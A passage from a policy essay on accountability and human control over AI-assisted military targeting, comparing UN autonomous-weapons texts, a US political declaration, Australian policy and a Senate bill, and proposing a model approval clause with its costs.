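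Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, welcomed much of this in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) but said that responsibility is meaningful only if the weapon is under meaningful human control. Otherwise, a state could comply by naming an officer who has no real influence over what the weapon attacks. Sparrow thought it unjust to punish such a person.

The group adopted a final version on 4 September 2026, after late cuts. In the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), the chair, Robert in den Bosch, explains some of them. He removed a paragraph on making and transferring unlawful weapons because some states rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might have weakened their existing duties. He reduced another paragraph to its "essence" to avoid interfering in states' internal matters. That paragraph came near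 the end of the text, where the December draft dealt with accountability and investigations, so the cut probably affected one of those subjects.

Before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard, and that "must" only restates duties each state already has, according to the United Nations transcript. Russia told a meeting the following week that states should choose the forms and methods of control themselves, as the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records. If these readings prevail, the text will add little to the existing duty to verify targets.

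The text also leaves out most decision support, because it covers only systems "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without an operator's intervention, and a general who approves a target list has intervened. For weapons that attack groups of targets, the chair, much like Directive 3000.09, counted a weapon as autonomous if officers choose only a category of target and the weapon finds the members.

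The definition may also cover more than states intended. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari notes that earlier drafts required the parts of a system to be "functionally integrated", while the final version requires only that they operate together. Since the definition depends on what the parts can do together, a sensor or an analysis program that supplies information to a weapon might count as part of it. On that reading, a targeting program linked to missile launchers could be an autonomous weapon if it could skip the approval step, even while an officer still approved every strike. Sari says it is unclear whether states meant this, and the ones that insisted on narrow wording elsewhere would probably deny it.

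In November the member states met to decide what to do with the text. They gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draw up an instrument and put off deciding whether it will bind anyone. Some accounts describe this as an agreement to negotiate rules, but JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) explains that the states did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Decisions under the existing treaty require consensus, so opposition from the United States and Russia was enough to prevent a stronger agreement.

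A stronger mandate had wide support. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that in October Peru's ambassador proposed negotiations to finish a draft protocol by 2028, and that 163 countries voted for a related UN resolution days later. Switzerland, which chaired the November conference, called the compromise a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules. The talks are unlikely to bind anyone before 2029.

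### A declaration, a policy and a bill

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023, covers decision support as well as weapons. More than 50 states have endorsed it. It calls for senior officials to oversee uses with serious consequences, for design records that defence staff can audit, and for training so that the people who use or approve a system understand its limits. These commitments concern the system more than the target. A general trained on the software could meet them and still not know that the record on building 137 was six years old. The declaration is not legally binding and sets no penalty.

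Australia's defence department published an AI policy in March 2026 that requires lawfulness, adherence to values-based principles and proportionate controls. According to an article in The Cove, the policy does not yet set the standard a commander must meet, and the targeting doctrine that could do so is still under review. In the article's example, an officer has 90 seconds to approve a target that an ally's software has recommended with a confidence of 0.94, and has to ask a lawyer over the radio whether Australia's standard applies or the ally's. The officer cannot tell from the score how old the evidence is or whether anyone has confirmed it by other means.

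The article also suggests procedures that units could try. Before approval, the operator would read out the recommendation, the confidence score, the name of the model and any doubts about where the data came from, and the commander would acknowledge each one. A second person would have to agree to riskier strikes. The legal officer would ask whether the target is lawful based on evidence independent of the AI. These suggestions are more specific about the moment of approval than any of the official texts, but they are not policy.

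The most relevant proposal in the US Congress is the Senate committee's defence bill, which would extend the "appropriate" standard to planning attacks with AI and require records of how systems select targets. The Pentagon can revise a directive by itself but could not revise a statute. A new statute might also tighten OpenAI's contract without renegotiation, because the contract allows only lawful uses.

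The duty to keep records could be the bill's most useful part. It might have helped after the 2024 strikes in Iraq and Syria, when Central Command could not say what AI had contributed. But a record of the software's reasoning does not show what the approver saw. In the Minab case, it might show why Maven recommended the school, but not who bypassed the warnings.

The table sets out the main answers in each text.

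| Text | Who | Which act | What moment | What information | What record | What consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's clause | An unnamed "human decisionmaker" | Decisions that existing rules reserve for a person | No answer | No answer | No answer | OpenAI may end the contract |
| UN principle, 2019 | A human | Decisions on using weapons | The weapon's whole life | No answer | No answer | No answer |
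| UN draft, December 2025 | States and individuals in a chain of command | Decisions about autonomous weapons | The weapon's whole life | Enough to anticipate the effects | Reports on incidents | Investigation and "appropriate action" |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Senior officials and trained users | Developing and using military AI | The system's whole life | The system's abilities and limits | Design records | None |
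| Australian policy, 2026 | Left to doctrine | Use of AI in defence | Legal review of new weapons | Left to doctrine | No clear answer | No clear answer |
| Senate defence bill | No clear answer | Planning attacks with AI | During planning | Enough for "appropriate" judgment | The data and logic behind target selection | No clear answer |

None of these texts clearly requires the approver to see the date of the evidence. Several leave the difficult part to another document. OpenAI's contract depends on Pentagon policy, which depends on what Pentagon personnel consider appropriate, and Australia's policy depends on doctrine that is still under review. The law of war does require feasible checks, but the texts in the table don't make clear whether anyone had to open the folder on building 137.

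### The case for broad wording

States agree more easily on broad wording about responsibility. Any one of the 128 states at the UN talks could block the text, so a paragraph specifying which officer must look at which evidence would not have passed. Portugal's delegate said in September that the optimal is the enemy of the good, and Switzerland called the draft a "minimum substantive basis" for going further. States with very different armies have now accepted that a human chain of command must answer for autonomous weapons, and later talks can build on that.

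A general phrase can also adapt to circumstances, as the American government argues in defending the wording of Directive 3000.09, and it is harder to satisfy mechanically. Officers could comply with a rule requiring 60 seconds per target by simply waiting 60 seconds. A requirement for "appropriate" judgment at least allows an investigator to say that a minute of staring at a screen was not enough.

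Investigators and courts can work with vague standards. The law of war requires "feasible" precautions, which is hardly more precise than "appropriate", yet the UN mission and some lawyers used that standard to examine the Minab strike in detail. Domestic courts have turned the loose phrase "reasonable care" into fairly specific rules for drivers, doctors and factory owners.

But they did so by deciding thousands of cases and publishing their reasons. Mistaken strikes seldom reach a court, and the American inquiry into Minab is still unpublished. Without such decisions, "appropriate" will stay about as vague as it was when officials chose it. A broad standard would constrain people more if a narrower rule required someone to keep the evidence and publish a judgment on it.

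### A clause that answers all six questions

A clause for a national law or a military regulation might read:

> Before a force attacks a target that software has nominated or ranked, an officer with the power to refuse must approve that target. The officer must first see the date and source of the newest evidence identifying the target, the name of the person who checked it, and any unresolved warning. Evidence more than two years old counts as a warning. Approval expires after 72 hours, or sooner if new evidence raises doubt. The system must log what the officer saw and the officer's written reason for overriding any warning. The commander who sets the number of targets and reviewers must sign for both in the same log. If the attack harms civilians or a protected place, an investigator outside the command must receive the log within 30 days and publish findings within six months. An officer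 or commander who fails in these duties loses authority over strikes and faces military discipline. This clause does not apply to defence against incoming missiles.

The general could still approve 200 buildings two days ahead. But 20 of them would carry warnings, and the general would have to write a reason for each of those or have analysts spend ten hours rechecking the records.

The most obvious drawback is the time required. If each approval takes two minutes, 200 buildings take one person 6 hours and 40 minutes, or five officers 80 minutes each. The roughly 1,000 targets from the first day of the attack on Iran would take ten officers 3 hours and 20 minutes each, which they could spread over the three days beforehand. That seems manageable for planned strikes. The delay is harder to justify for a launcher that will disappear in four minutes, because it may fire during the minute an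 officer spends writing a reason.

The clause also encourages excessive caution. It penalises an officer for a careless approval but not for a needless refusal, so some officers will turn down sound targets to protect themselves. An army would have to watch for this, perhaps by reviewing a sample of refusals as well.

The officer who signs could also become a moral crumple zone. The commander's signature on the number of targets and reviewers is meant to prevent this by letting an investigator ask who gave five analysts 200 folders. It may not be enough, because an inquiry under pressure might still stop at the first name in the log.

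People would find ways to comply without giving real reasons. An officer could paste "operational necessity" into all 20 boxes, though an investigator would at least see the repetition. A command that dislikes writing reasons could set its software to issue fewer warnings, so the clause fixes one of the warnings in advance. The logs would also be valuable to an enemy who stole them.

Some mistakes would still happen even if everyone complied honestly. The operators in the Kabul strike had hours of current video and misread it, so a rule about old records and unresolved warnings might not have prevented the strike.

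Politics is probably the greatest obstacle. The UN talks could not adopt such a clause while states there insist on choosing their own forms of control. Congress could impose it on American forces, but would then need to make sure the investigator's findings came out on time, perhaps by withholding money until they did. An Australian officer using an American system would also need access to the American log.

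A software company could supply part of this without waiting for a law by building its product to show the date of the newest evidence with every nomination, and a warning if that evidence is old. If Mulligan is right that the Pentagon objected to suppliers governing its operations and not to how their models behave, the Pentagon should accept this, since the date and warning would not stop anyone from ordering a strike. The approver would have better information, but the company could not decide what happens to a general who ignores it.
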